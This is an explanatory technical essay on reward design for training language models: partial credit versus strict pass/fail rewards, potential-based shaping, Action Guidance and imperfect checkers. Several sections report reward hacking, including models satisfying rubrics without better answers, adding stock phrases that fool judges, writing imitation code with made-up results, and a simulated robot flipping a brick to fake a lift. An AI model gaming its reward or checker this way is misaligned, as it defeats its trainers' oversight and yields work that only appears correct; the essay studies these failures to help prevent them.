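Sun and colleagues tried to shorten the 450-step wait in two ways. The first was to save successful attempts and add up to three of them to the group whenever the same puzzle came up again. The sudden rise came earlier, but the model then took longer to approach 100%, possibly because an older version of the policy had written the saved attempts.

They then added feedback. When an attempt failed, the program showed the model the failed tests and let it continue writing once. This also made the rise come earlier, but it made training less stable. The model often kept its original answer despite the feedback.

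Easier puzzles could replace the per-test stage, but only some worked. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model mastered HAS almost completely after practicing on REGEX, where the factory has to match a pattern such as one or more copies of RBR. Its pass rate on HAS stayed low after it practiced on COMPR, where the factory has to read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. REGEX and HAS both require tracking a pattern, so, as with the star graphs, a shared procedure probably matters more than similar difficulty.

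Per-test reward failed on a harder family, PREPEND, where the factory must add a string such as BR to the start of the tape. The reward rose a little and then levelled off, but the full-pass rate stayed at zero.

The rules of the game suggest why. A factory can paint only on the end of the tape, so to put BR at the front it has to paint a marker, then BR, and then move every original symbol from the front to the end. Removing the marker then leaves BR at the front. A much simpler factory paints BR on the end and stops. This gives the right result when the tape is empty or already consists of repeated BRs, so it may pass a few tests. But it contains only a small part of the full solution, and adding the marker without the other steps would lose the credit it has.

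The sudden rise also appeared when the same model learned, with the strict reward from the start, to write programs that predict the path of a bouncing ball. It could already solve some of these tasks, and its full-pass rate jumped to about 70% around step 200. A 14-billion-parameter model from another family, Nemotron, also showed a long wait and then a sudden rise on HAS. On REGEX, where Qwen sometimes passed before training, 100 steps of per-test reward made later progress faster and steadier. In one REGEX run, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had learned the task.

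The bouncing-ball model solved 60% to 70% of tasks that combined skills it had practised separately, such as handling a moving container with gravity. But it solved fewer than 10% of the hard versions of familiar tasks, and almost none of the tasks that required recognizing an unusual, perfectly repeating path.

### Ordinary programming problems

Li and colleagues tested per-test reward on a mixture of programming problems, many of which their models could already solve. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters for 768 steps each. In the main comparison, the model learned faster at first with per-test reward, but the final results were similar. Per-test reward reached 40.9% on pass@1 and 55.6% on pass@16, while strict reward reached 40.6% and 57.6%. With Qwen3-4B, pass@1 was higher with strict reward (46.4%) than with per-test reward (44.2%).

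Per-test reward didn't enable the model to solve a new set of problems either. In the main comparison, both trained models solved 2,650 of the 3,521 training problems at least once, and both failed 774. Of the remaining 97, one model solved 52 and the other solved 45.

Li and colleagues also tried a version of DELTA's recipe, switching from per-test to strict reward after 256 steps. The final scores were 40.6% for pass@1 and 57.8% for pass@16, almost identical to those with strict reward throughout.

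The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with DELTA. All the HAS puzzles use the same basic procedure, so solving one for the first time can help with hundreds of others. The model also had no passes to learn from on those puzzles under the strict reward. In Li and colleagues' mixture, the strict reward gave the model plenty of passes to learn from, and the problems still unsolved may each have needed something different.

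Li and colleagues examined what partial credit does before a first pass, using 392 problems on which all 16 attempts had failed. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied a correct program for each. After one small training step using the per-test rewards, the probability of the correct program hardly changed on most problems. When they added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group of attempts, the original program's probability rose noticeably.

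DeepSeek-R1 also compared the failed programs with the correct one. It counted a program as helpful if a small repair might fix it, and as harmful if it used the wrong algorithm, fitted only the tests or ran too slowly. On 116 of the 318 problems where the group contained both kinds (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. On 225 of the 392 problems, at least one harmful program got a positive advantage while a helpful one got a negative advantage.

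The share of tests passed was a poor guide but still somewhat useful, since the best helpful program passed at least as many tests as the best harmful one on nearly two thirds of the problems that had both. The one-step experiment followed only one correct program, written by another model. Training could have made a different correct program more likely, or taught general skills that became useful only after many steps, as seems to have happened in DELTA.

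### Giving harder tests more weight

Part of the problem is that most tests may be easy. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on TACO, a collection of programming problems. On 53% of the problems, the model's attempts passed more than 90% of the tests at least 80% of the time.

Suppose a problem has 90 easy tests and ten hard ones. Program A passes all the easy tests and none of the hard ones, for a score of 90%. Program B passes 80 easy tests and five hard ones, for a score of 85%. The ordinary per-test reward is higher for A, although B has made progress on the tests the model usually fails.

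Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, divides a test's weight by roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate. If the easy tests share one point and the hard tests share another, A earns 1 point and B earns about 1.39. VeRPO then gives extra weight to tests that few attempts pass and adds a separate reward for passing every test.

In the experiments, Qwen3-8B had up to four turns to correct its program. On difficult Codeforces competition problems, pass@1 was 31.6% with ordinary GRPO, 29.4% with raw per-test reward and 40.4% with VeRPO. VeRPO reached 34.7% without the per-test part, so about three percentage points of its nine-point gain over GRPO came from other changes.

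VeRPO also reduced the share of groups that gave no update, from 60–70% with pass/fail reward to below 25% for most of training. But these figures don't measure how many problems went from no passes to a first pass. Reweighting a test doesn't help if no attempt passes it, because every attempt gets zero from it at any weight. If that test requires the one idea the model is missing, the model has to reach that idea through credit from the other tests.

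Some rewards give a program credit before it passes any tests. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a program earns 0.2 for valid syntax, a total of 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The rest depends on the share of tests passed. This could help a model whose programs usually crash or print nothing. For a model that already writes working code, it mostly adds the same 0.6 to every attempt, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average reward.

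### Credit without tests

Many tasks have no set of tests that can be scored separately. One alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to score an answer. A rubric for a physics problem might give credit for choosing the right equation even if the final number is wrong. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, rubrics can be used alongside a checker or in place of one.

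The quality of the rubric matters. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) found that rubrics from a fairly weak model couldn't match test-based rewards for training coding agents. The researchers therefore had a stronger model write rubrics in advance by comparing different continuations of an attempt with their test results. They kept a new rubric only if it ranked the continuations more accurately than the previous one. This method requires some continuations to do better than others, because if all of them earn zero, the test results can't show which rubric is more accurate.

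A model can also learn to satisfy the rubric without giving a better answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that judges using a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original. The trained model improved on completeness and on criteria that only required something to be present, but its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Better judges reduced the problem but couldn't compensate for faults the rubric didn't mention.

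Step-level rewards instead score parts of an attempt. Some estimate a step's value by sampling continuations and counting how many pass, which is why their scores stayed at zero on the star graphs. Others, such as GRPO-VPS, don't need any attempt to pass. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how GRPO-VPS measures the probability the model assigns to the known correct answer after each part of its reasoning. On the original lock, a correct first digit would raise the probability of the full code from one in a million to one in 100,000, even if the attempt went on to fail. This extra information comes from the answer key, so the method can't be used on a problem whose answer nobody knows.

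A separately trained model can also score steps when every attempt fails, but the learner then optimizes for any mistakes in those scores too. *VeriGate* (2026) limits this problem by using such scores only when the checker's rewards are uninformative. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), four kinds of step-level credit beat a GRPO baseline in seven of eight comparisons on language tasks. One of the four ranks the failed attempts within each group, so it could provide a signal before the first pass. However, the comparisons use overall test scores, which don't separate out problems that began with no passes.

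### The price of scoring every step

The most careful comparison of step-level and pass/fail rewards is *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* by Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026). They scored steps by sampling continuations, much as VinePPO does, with five cuts per attempt and up to four continuations per cut. They then multiplied this step-level credit by a weight and added it to the usual GRPO advantage.

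With a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, results were equivalent to ordinary GRPO's within a margin of three percentage points over 14 seeds. With a weight of 5, accuracy was 12.4 points lower. The step-level update still pointed in almost the right direction throughout, so bad estimates don't explain the drop in accuracy. But the model drifted about 30 times as far from its starting point as it did with low weights, and its choices became much more random. Singh and colleagues think the model over-optimized the reward.

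Singh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from MATH, where some of its attempts already passed. Its accuracy was about 25% early in the high-weight runs, before it fell to 12%. Some problems may have had no passes, but Singh and colleagues don't report results for those separately. Their results therefore show that step-level credit added little for a model that was already getting rewards, but not whether such credit can lead to a first reward.

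The experiments do give a good idea of how much computation step-level credit takes. With four continuations at each cut, the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. In a second set of experiments with a lower learning rate, step-level credit was 1.5 points ahead of GRPO after the same number of updates. With the same number of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. With the same training time, GRPO was 7.8 points ahead.

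On a very hard problem, the continuations also serve as extra tries. Eight attempts with 20 continuations each give 168 chances to pass and use about as many tokens as 88 complete attempts. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the 168 tries would include a pass at most 15% of the time, compared with 8% for the 88 complete attempts. But this method discards the continuations after scoring them, so the learner gets credit for the beginning of a successful solution but doesn't train on the end.

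Singh and colleagues had more success choosing problems that the model was likely to solve about half the time. With the same number of tokens, this improved accuracy by 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another, though ordinary GRPO with a better learning rate came within half a point of this method. When most of the problems were too hard, the method moved training towards easier ones. That makes better use of the tokens but leaves fewer attempts at problems the model has never solved.

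## When does partial credit change which behaviour is best?

Suppose a programming task has ten tests and a learner can follow one of two policies. The first passes all ten tests on 30% of its attempts and none on the rest. The second passes exactly nine tests every time. With a pass/fail checker that requires all ten tests, their average rewards are 0.3 and 0. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the averages are 0.3 and 0.9, so training favours the second policy, even though it never solves the task.

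Even a perfect learner would choose the near miss here, which makes this problem worse than the plateau in the previous section. On the plateau, the learner had only stopped moving towards the full solution, which was still the best answer.

Smaller partial credit keeps the original ranking. If passing nine tests earns c, the all-or-nothing policy still ranks first as long as c is below 0.3. But if that policy fully solves the problem only once in a million attempts, c has to be below a millionth, which is too little to teach the learner much.

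A policy that passes all ten tests every time would earn 1 under either reward, and no other policy could earn more. So when the learner gets a single score at the end of an attempt, partial credit changes which behaviour is best only if the learner can't succeed every time. That might be because it lacks some information, the task involves luck, or the network is too small.

On the original lock, credit for each correct digit doesn't change which behaviour is best, because the correct code earns the most. Now suppose the lock's code changes before each attempt. It always has five 0s and one 1, and the 1 is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. The learner can't see the code, so no policy opens the lock more than one time in six.

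| Entry | Chance of opening the lock | Average share of digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100000 | 1 in 6 | 72% |
| 000000 | 0 | 83% |

Suppose a lock's six-digit code has five 0s and one 1, and the 1 is equally likely to be in any position. Entering 000000 always gets five digits right but never opens the lock. Entering 100000 opens it one time in six and otherwise gets four digits right, for an average of about 4.3. Per-digit credit therefore favours 000000, even though it can't succeed, because 0 is the most likely digit in every position.

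### Credit that a learner can collect again and again

When a learner earns rewards during an attempt, partial credit can change the best behaviour even if perfect success is possible. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the learner received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on a 1999 paper with the same title).

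Klassen gives a simpler version in which each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 points for each move towards the goal, such a move earns 2 points overall, while a move away still loses 1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 point. The bicycle can always earn another point by doing this once more before finishing, so heading straight for the goal is never best.

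Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. With a reward only for stacking, the arm learned nothing. They then gave rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres and 1 for stacking it. The arm learned to grasp the brick but not to stack it. It learned the full task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the arm approached the first brick and then carried it towards the second. The final policy succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

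Some of the rewards they tried along the way produced odd behaviour. In one case, the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point, and the robot learned to flip the brick over instead of picking it up. Presumably, flipping it raised that point far enough to count as a lift. In another, the robot avoided stacking because it would lose the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward.

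The published reward values suggest that the second failure was a learning problem, not a change in which behaviour was best. The arm earned rewards at each of an attempt's 150 steps, so holding the brick up throughout would earn at most 37.5 points at 0.25 per step. Policies that reliably stacked the bricks averaged more than 100. Briefly giving up the grasping reward to stack the bricks therefore earned more overall, but a learner that had never stacked them could not have learned this from its rewards. The failed runs may have used different rewards, though, since Popov and colleagues were still designing them.

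They also did without partial credit by starting attempts at random points along the path of an already trained policy. With only the reward for stacking, every run learned the task within a million steps. This guided start requires a policy that can already do the task.

Among experiments on language models, the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues come closest to the two-policy example, because the ranking of the trained and original models depended on whether the judges used the rubric. Neither group of judges was a strict checker, so we can't say which model solved more tasks.

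### Progress payments that cancel out

The bicycle would have no reason to circle if moving away from the goal cost as much as moving towards it earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method called potential-based shaping. The trainer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that gives every state a number. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it earns its usual reward plus

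F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

In Klassen's bicycle example, the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal. With no discounting, a move forward now earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and then back totals −2, the same as without the extra reward.

To see why this works in general, suppose an attempt passes through states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_T. The shaping rewards, discounted to the start, add up to

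[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)].

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero at the end of every attempt, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The learner's actions can't change the starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's average total by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank. If attempts never end, discounting shrinks the first term to zero as long as the potentials stay within a fixed range.

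The condition on the potential at the end of an attempt is easy to overlook. Suppose an attempt on the lock that clicks after each correct digit ends at the first wrong digit. The potential is the number of correct digits so far divided by six, and there is no discounting. If the learner gets the first five digits right, it earns 1/6 for each. If the potential is still 5/6 after a wrong final digit, the total stays at 5/6, which is ordinary partial credit. If the potential instead drops to zero whenever an attempt ends, the last step subtracts 5/6 and the total is zero. An attempt that opens the lock then earns 1 in total, the same as without shaping.

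Giving every final state the same nonzero potential would also work without discounting, because every policy would get the same extra amount. With discounting, that amount would depend on how long the attempt lasted, so the learner might gain by finishing sooner or later than it should. If a program stops an attempt at a time limit and leaves the last state's potential in the total, it rewards the learner for being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

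The share of tests a finished program passes isn't potential-based shaping, because the potential would have to depend on the final state. A program that passes nine of ten tests would need a final potential of 0.9, which the theorem doesn't allow. Those 0.9 points put the nine-test policy ahead. A trainer could instead use the share of tests passed by an unfinished draft as the potential while the model is still writing, but would have to subtract that credit at the end.

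*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, unless we know more about the task, an added reward that isn't potential-based may make a suboptimal policy look best. Some of these rewards are harmless, such as per-digit credit on the original lock. A later paper, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), extends the result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a particular task.

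### Why the safe version doesn't help GRPO

The guarantee also limits how much potential-based shaping can help a learner that has never passed. GRPO compares the total rewards of attempts at the same problem. These attempts all start from the same state, so shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each total, and subtracting the group average removes it. If every attempt fails, every advantage is still zero.

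Scoring each action separately doesn't change this. Many policy gradient methods multiply the push towards an action by the rewards that come after it, which Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, write as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

By the same cancellation, shaping turns Gₜ into Gₜ − Φ(sₜ). The extra term depends on the current state but not on the action the learner takes there. In any state, the pushes towards the possible actions average to zero, so multiplying them all by −Φ(sₜ) adds nothing to the average update. The exact gradient is therefore the same with or without shaping, and it is still tiny on a problem where one attempt in a million passes.

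Partial credit does change individual updates. On the clicking lock, once a failed attempt has three digits right, its remaining rewards add up to −1/2. If the next digit is wrong, the learner loses the 1/2 immediately. If it is right, the learner earns 1/6 and later loses 4/6. Both digits therefore get the same negative push, which adds noise but no information about the code.

### What helps before the first pass

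Shaping can still speed up learners that evaluate an action before the attempt ends. Q-learning, the clearest case, estimates an action's value from the immediate reward and its current estimate of the next state's value, so it can use the credit for a correct digit before the attempt fails.

Suppose a Q-learner on the clicking lock starts with every value at zero, always picks the digit with the highest value, and breaks ties at random. After each step, it completely replaces its old estimate. Without shaping, every value stays at zero until the lock opens, which takes a million attempts on average. With shaping, a correct first digit gets a value of 1/6 as soon as the learner tries it, while a wrong one stays at zero. From the second position on, a wrong digit gets a negative value, so the learner doesn't try it again. The learner makes nine wrong guesses on average in the first position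 and 4.5 in each of the others. Each failed attempt ends with one wrong guess, so the lock opens after about 33 attempts.

GRPO would learn nothing from the same reward on the same lock until one of its attempts passed. A trainer who adds potential-based shaping therefore has to consider the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that the benefit to a Q-learner amounts to a better starting guess. Take one learner that receives shaping rewards, and another that doesn't but adds Φ(s) to its initial value for every action in state s. For the shaped learner, the correction after each step is proportional to

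r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The other learner's values are higher by Φ(s) in the current state and by Φ(s′) in the next one. Putting those values into the ordinary correction gives the same expression, so the learners make the same changes if they have the same experiences. They also choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between values in a state, as they do in most common methods, including always taking the highest-valued action and sampling from a softmax.

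Wiewiora concludes that when there is a separate table entry for each state and action, a trainer might as well set the starting values and leave the rewards alone. If those values are too low, the time a learner needs to reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The growth is only polynomial if they are too high and the environment is predictable, because each disappointing result lowers the value of the action just taken, so the learner moves on to actions it hasn't tried. A badly chosen potential can therefore slow learning, even though it doesn't change the best policy.

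Learners that combine a policy with a learned estimate of each state's value, called a critic, can benefit in a similar way. If the critic starts at zero on the clicking lock, a correct digit initially looks 1/6 better than expected. The critic gradually learns to predict the credit the learner will lose at the end of the attempt. Once its estimates are exact, the potentials cancel and the advantage is the same as without shaping. The help is temporary, but it may last long enough to produce a first pass.

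Looking only a few steps ahead can have the same effect. If the learner adds up rewards over only the next h steps, the shaping rewards leave γʰΦ(sₜ₊ₕ) in the sum. This term acts as a guess at what the rest of the attempt is worth, which is useful if the potential is accurate. But the theorem no longer guarantees the original ranking, because the learner never counts the later shaping rewards that would cancel the term.

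The best potential would be the true value of each state under the best policy. Klassen notes that every state would then have an optimal shaped value of zero. The best action would earn zero on average and every other action less, so the learner would only have to look one step ahead. Anyone who knew those values would already know how to do the task, but a rough estimate can help too. In one of the examples in the slides, a learner crosses a grid at a cost of 1 per move, and its intended move works 80% of the time. A sensible potential is

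Φ(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8,

which estimates the cost of the remaining moves. In another example, the learner has to collect four flags in order before reaching the goal, and the potential rises with each flag. This is partial credit for completing parts of a task, but in a form that doesn't change the best policy.

### Taking the partial credit away

A trainer can also use ordinary partial credit at first and remove it later. One way is to fade it out gradually, using the reward

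β × (share of tests passed) + (1 − β) × (strict reward)

and lowering β from 1 to 0. The nine-test policy earns 0.9β on average and the all-or-nothing policy 0.3. The original ranking returns once β falls below one third, well before the partial credit is gone.

The learner's behaviour may take much longer to recover. Suppose the learner uses a softmax to choose between the two policies and follows the exact gradient. Its preference shifts at a speed proportional to the difference between their average rewards. With credit for the share of tests passed, the difference is 0.6 in favour of the nine-test policy. After a switch to the strict reward, it is 0.3 in favour of the all-or-nothing policy. The preference then shifts back at half the speed, so undoing 1,000 updates with partial credit takes 2,000 strict updates. If β instead falls steadily to zero over 1,000 updates, the learner needs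 another 500 strict updates to return to its starting point.

Real training has to sample attempts, which makes recovery less certain. If the learner now chooses the all-or-nothing policy only 0.1% of the time, it passes three times in 10,000 attempts. With groups of 16 attempts, about one group in 210 contains a pass, and the rest give no update. If the learner now always chooses the nine-test policy, the strict reward stays at zero and the learner never switches back.

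In this example, partial credit only hinders the learner, because learning the nine-test policy doesn't help it learn the all-or-nothing policy. The lock that changes its code is a more realistic case, because partial credit helps at first and then does harm. Suppose all ten digits are equally likely in every position at first, and the learner follows the exact gradient of the per-digit credit. As 0 becomes more likely, the learner gets the five 0s in the code right more often, and its chance of opening the lock rises from one in a million to about 0.9%. But the code also contains a 1, and training makes 1s rarer, so that chance then falls back towards zero as the learner settles on 000000.

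Switching to the strict reward when the share of full passes peaks would work well, since about one in seven groups of 16 attempts then contains a pass. If the trainer waits until the chance of a 1 in each position is only 0.01%, that falls to about one group in 630. The partial-credit reward rises the whole time, so the trainer can't use it to spot the peak. The trainer needs to log the share of full passes separately and switch when it stops rising. A trainer who misses the peak can go back to an earlier saved copy of the policy.

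Full passes may be too rare to measure reliably. Sun and colleagues made the switch successfully in DELTA when full passes were still very rare, so a low pass rate does not mean a switch will fail, provided the run can continue long enough to produce some passes.

### Separate policies for the two rewards

Huang and Ontañón keep the two rewards apart by training two policies at once. Both learn from the same attempts, but the auxiliary policy uses the reward with partial credit, while the main policy uses only the original reward. The auxiliary policy chooses about 95% of the actions at first. Its share later falls, usually to zero, so that the main policy takes over.

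This method, called Action Guidance, was tested on three tasks in a simplified real-time strategy game. In the attack task, the learner earned a point for each valid attack. In the production task, it earned a point for each combat unit it built, which first required gathering resources and building barracks. In the full game, it earned 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss against an opponent that played mostly at random.

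Extra rewards can easily outweigh the real goal. In the full game, a learner with partial credit earned 7 points for each combat unit and only 5 for a win, so it could earn more by building one extra unit than by winning. It also earned points for gathering resources and attacking. In Huang and Ontañón's example, this learner was still building and fighting after 6,000 units of game time, while one trained with Action Guidance was about to win after 440.

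The table gives average scores on the original reward over ten runs. In the short schedule, the auxiliary policy dominated for 800,000 steps and handed over during the next million. In the long schedule, these periods lasted two million and seven million steps.

| Training | Attack | Production | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| With partial credit | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
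| Action Guidance, short | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Action Guidance, short, skipping zero-reward updates | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Action Guidance, long | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Action Guidance, long, skipping zero-reward updates | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |

The best evidence that separating the rewards can help comes from the full game, where the long schedule that skipped zero-reward updates averaged 0.52 and partial credit alone averaged 0.08. But the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 if that is what the paper's plus-or-minus figures mean. The short schedule did no better than training without any help.

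In the production task, learners trained with partial credit gathered all the resources before building any combat units. With Action Guidance on the short schedule, the main policy learned to do both at once. In the examples shown, it had three combat units by game time 890, compared with 1,410 for the learner with partial credit. But both kinds of training could reach similar totals, so in this task partial credit mainly changed when the learner built its units. The original reward favours earlier units only through discounting.

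The long schedule didn't fix the tendency to gather everything first. Huang and Ontañón suggest that longer guidance helps the main policy find the original reward more consistently, but also makes it more likely to copy the auxiliary policy's approach. The right amount of guidance therefore depends on the task, and giving the main policy only the original reward doesn't entirely prevent partial credit from influencing its behaviour.

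Part of the reason is how the main policy learns from actions it didn't choose. Exact importance weighting would make the updates very noisy, so Huang and Ontañón use a separate, clipped ratio for each action, much as Off-Context GRPO does for each token. They describe the result as a sort of imitation learning. As with hints, the less exact update probably lets the main policy learn from attempts it would almost never have produced itself.

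The main policy also sometimes became too certain of its actions after many attempts that earned nothing. GRPO wouldn't have updated on such attempts, but this method used a critic, whose errors can produce an update even when every reward is zero. One attempted fix was to skip updates when a batch contained no reward. This helped in some settings and hurt in others, and it didn't help learners that had only the original reward.

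Another version let the auxiliary policy choose half the actions even at the end of training. It did well on all three tasks, scoring 0.40 on the full game, but its behaviour still came partly from a policy trained on partial credit.

Action Guidance also needs the auxiliary policy to reach the original goal at least occasionally. This worked in the production task because a learner that gathers too many resources still eventually builds combat units. On the lock that changes its code, the auxiliary policy would learn to enter 000000. If it did so before any attempt had passed, its attempts would all fail from then on, and the main policy would have to find its first pass alone.

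## Could the first pass be a mistake by the checker?

Real checkers accept some wrong answers. A set of tests may miss the one case in which a program fails, and a language model acting as judge may fall for a confident explanation. Call such a result a false pass. Let p now be the probability that an attempt is correct, and e the probability that it is wrong but passes anyway. If the checker accepts every correct attempt, the pass rate is e + p, and the share of passes that are false is

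e / (e + p).

Suppose e is 0.001. On a problem the learner solves 30% of the time, about one pass in 300 is false, which hardly matters. On a problem with p = 0.00001, the false share is 0.001/0.00101, so the first pass has a 99% chance of being false. It also comes after about 990 attempts on average instead of 100,000, so the problem looks about a hundred times easier than it is.

Sampling more attempts makes a pass more likely but not more trustworthy, because the number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a version of the formula for checkers that also reject some correct answers, and the same is true there.

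Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on two collections of short programming tasks. They took programs that had passed the standard tests and ran them on a much fuller hidden set of tests. Weaker models' passes were false more often, as the formula predicts for a smaller p, though weaker models may also have a larger e. Some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

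### What one false pass does to the learner

Suppose the six-digit lock has a worn latch and also opens for any code that begins with 000. The real code has no 0 in its first three digits. A thousand wrong codes now open the lock, so false passes outnumber true ones by 1,000 to 1.

One false pass, with a step of size one, raises the probability of each digit the learner entered from 10% to 23%. The chance of a code beginning with 000 rises from one in 1,000 to one in 80. The correct first three digits become less likely, and p falls by 38% on average. False passes now outnumber true ones by about 20,000 to 1. If this continues until the learner always begins with 000, every attempt passes, every advantage is zero, and the updates stop.

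A false pass can crowd out the correct answer even when the two share no digits to compete over, just as near misses crowded out full solutions under per-test reward. Suppose false passes start with a probability of 0.001 and correct answers with 0.00001, and both earn the same reward. Under the exact gradient, by the time false passes make up 99.9% of attempts, correct answers are no more common than at the start.

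### When false passes only slow learning

The outlook is better if false passes strike at random. Suppose a correct attempt passes with probability τ, and every wrong attempt passes with the same probability f. Then

pass rate = τp + f(1 − p) = f + (τ − f)p,

and its gradient is (τ − f)∇p. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call the difference τ − f J. If J is positive, training still raises the share of correct answers on average, only more slowly. If J is zero, the average update vanishes. If J is negative, wrong attempts pass more often than correct ones, and training makes correct answers rarer.

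To test the effect of checker errors, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs with GRPO and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first try. The table gives averages over five runs.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
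| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results fit the predicted change of direction at zero. Rad and colleagues also predict that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged whenever J is positive, but the runs ended after 1,410 updates, too early to test that.

### Does the theory hold when p is near zero?

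J doesn't depend on p, so a checker that accepts every correct answer and 0.1% of wrong ones has a nearly perfect J of 0.999 even when p is 0.00001 and 99% of its passes are false. In the theory, these false passes do little harm because they are assumed to be spread over many different wrong attempts, whose pushes on the learner nearly cancel.

If the falsely passed attempts share a habit, their updates don't cancel. The gradient of the pass rate is ∇p + ∇e, where ∇e is e times the average update from a false pass. If the average updates from true and false passes are similar in length, ∇e is about 100 times as long as ∇p. Training then mostly teaches the habit, even though J is still 0.999.

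Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, state the assumption and note that real checkers can violate it. They cite work in which language-model judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase, and a learner can easily pick up such a phrase.

One of their corrections replaces the verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with

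(r − f) / (τ − f).

For the checker above, a pass still earns 1 and a failure now earns about −0.001. If one of 1,000 random wrong attempts passes, the rewards add up to zero. But a trick that always passes still earns 1 each time. Cai and colleagues report that their corrections also worked under less regular noise, but they tested them in ordinary mathematics training, not on problems with almost no correct attempts.

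When p is near zero, even random errors slow learning more than you would expect from J. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which false passes increase. In Rad and colleagues' equations, which assume an infinitely large group, a false-pass rate of 0.001 makes learning ten times slower at p = 0.00001 but barely changes J.

Luck also matters more. If the lock's latch slips at random once in 1,000 tries, the learner gets about 1,000 false passes before its first true one. Each false pass pushes the learner in a random direction, but the combined push is still about 32 times as large as a single one. With steps of size one, the learner would probably favour some arbitrary code before it ever entered the right one. Smaller steps reduce this drift but also make the eventual true pass less useful. These results for near-zero pass rates are inferences from the equations, since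 Rad and colleagues' model could already solve one problem in eight.

### Experiments with flaws a learner can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Their two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, answered about 20% correctly at first and about 90% after training with the perfect checker. Random errors only delayed learning. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format also only delayed it, because the models learned to use another format.

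Consistent false passes did lasting harm. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off. Accuracy also levelled off when the checker accepted any answer containing a certain polite opening word, which the model could add to otherwise sound reasoning. When the accepted word was one associated with programming, accuracy collapsed because the model began writing imitation code with a made-up result.

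The checker's initial error rate predicted the results poorly. Accepting close answers on only one side of the correct value lets fewer wrong answers through than accepting them on both sides, but it gave worse results, apparently because the models learned to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

A result from Egashira and colleagues seems to contradict the lock example. When they rewarded a less common phrase that tended to appear in wrong answers, the phrase often became rarer. But correct answers already made up about a fifth of attempts in those runs. Rad and colleagues show that when several answers earn the same reward, the one that starts out most common tends to become dominant. Correct reasoning starts out more common than the trick when p is 0.2, but less common when p is 0.00001. This would explain why the results differ, but nobody seems to have tested the same flaw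 at both starting rates.

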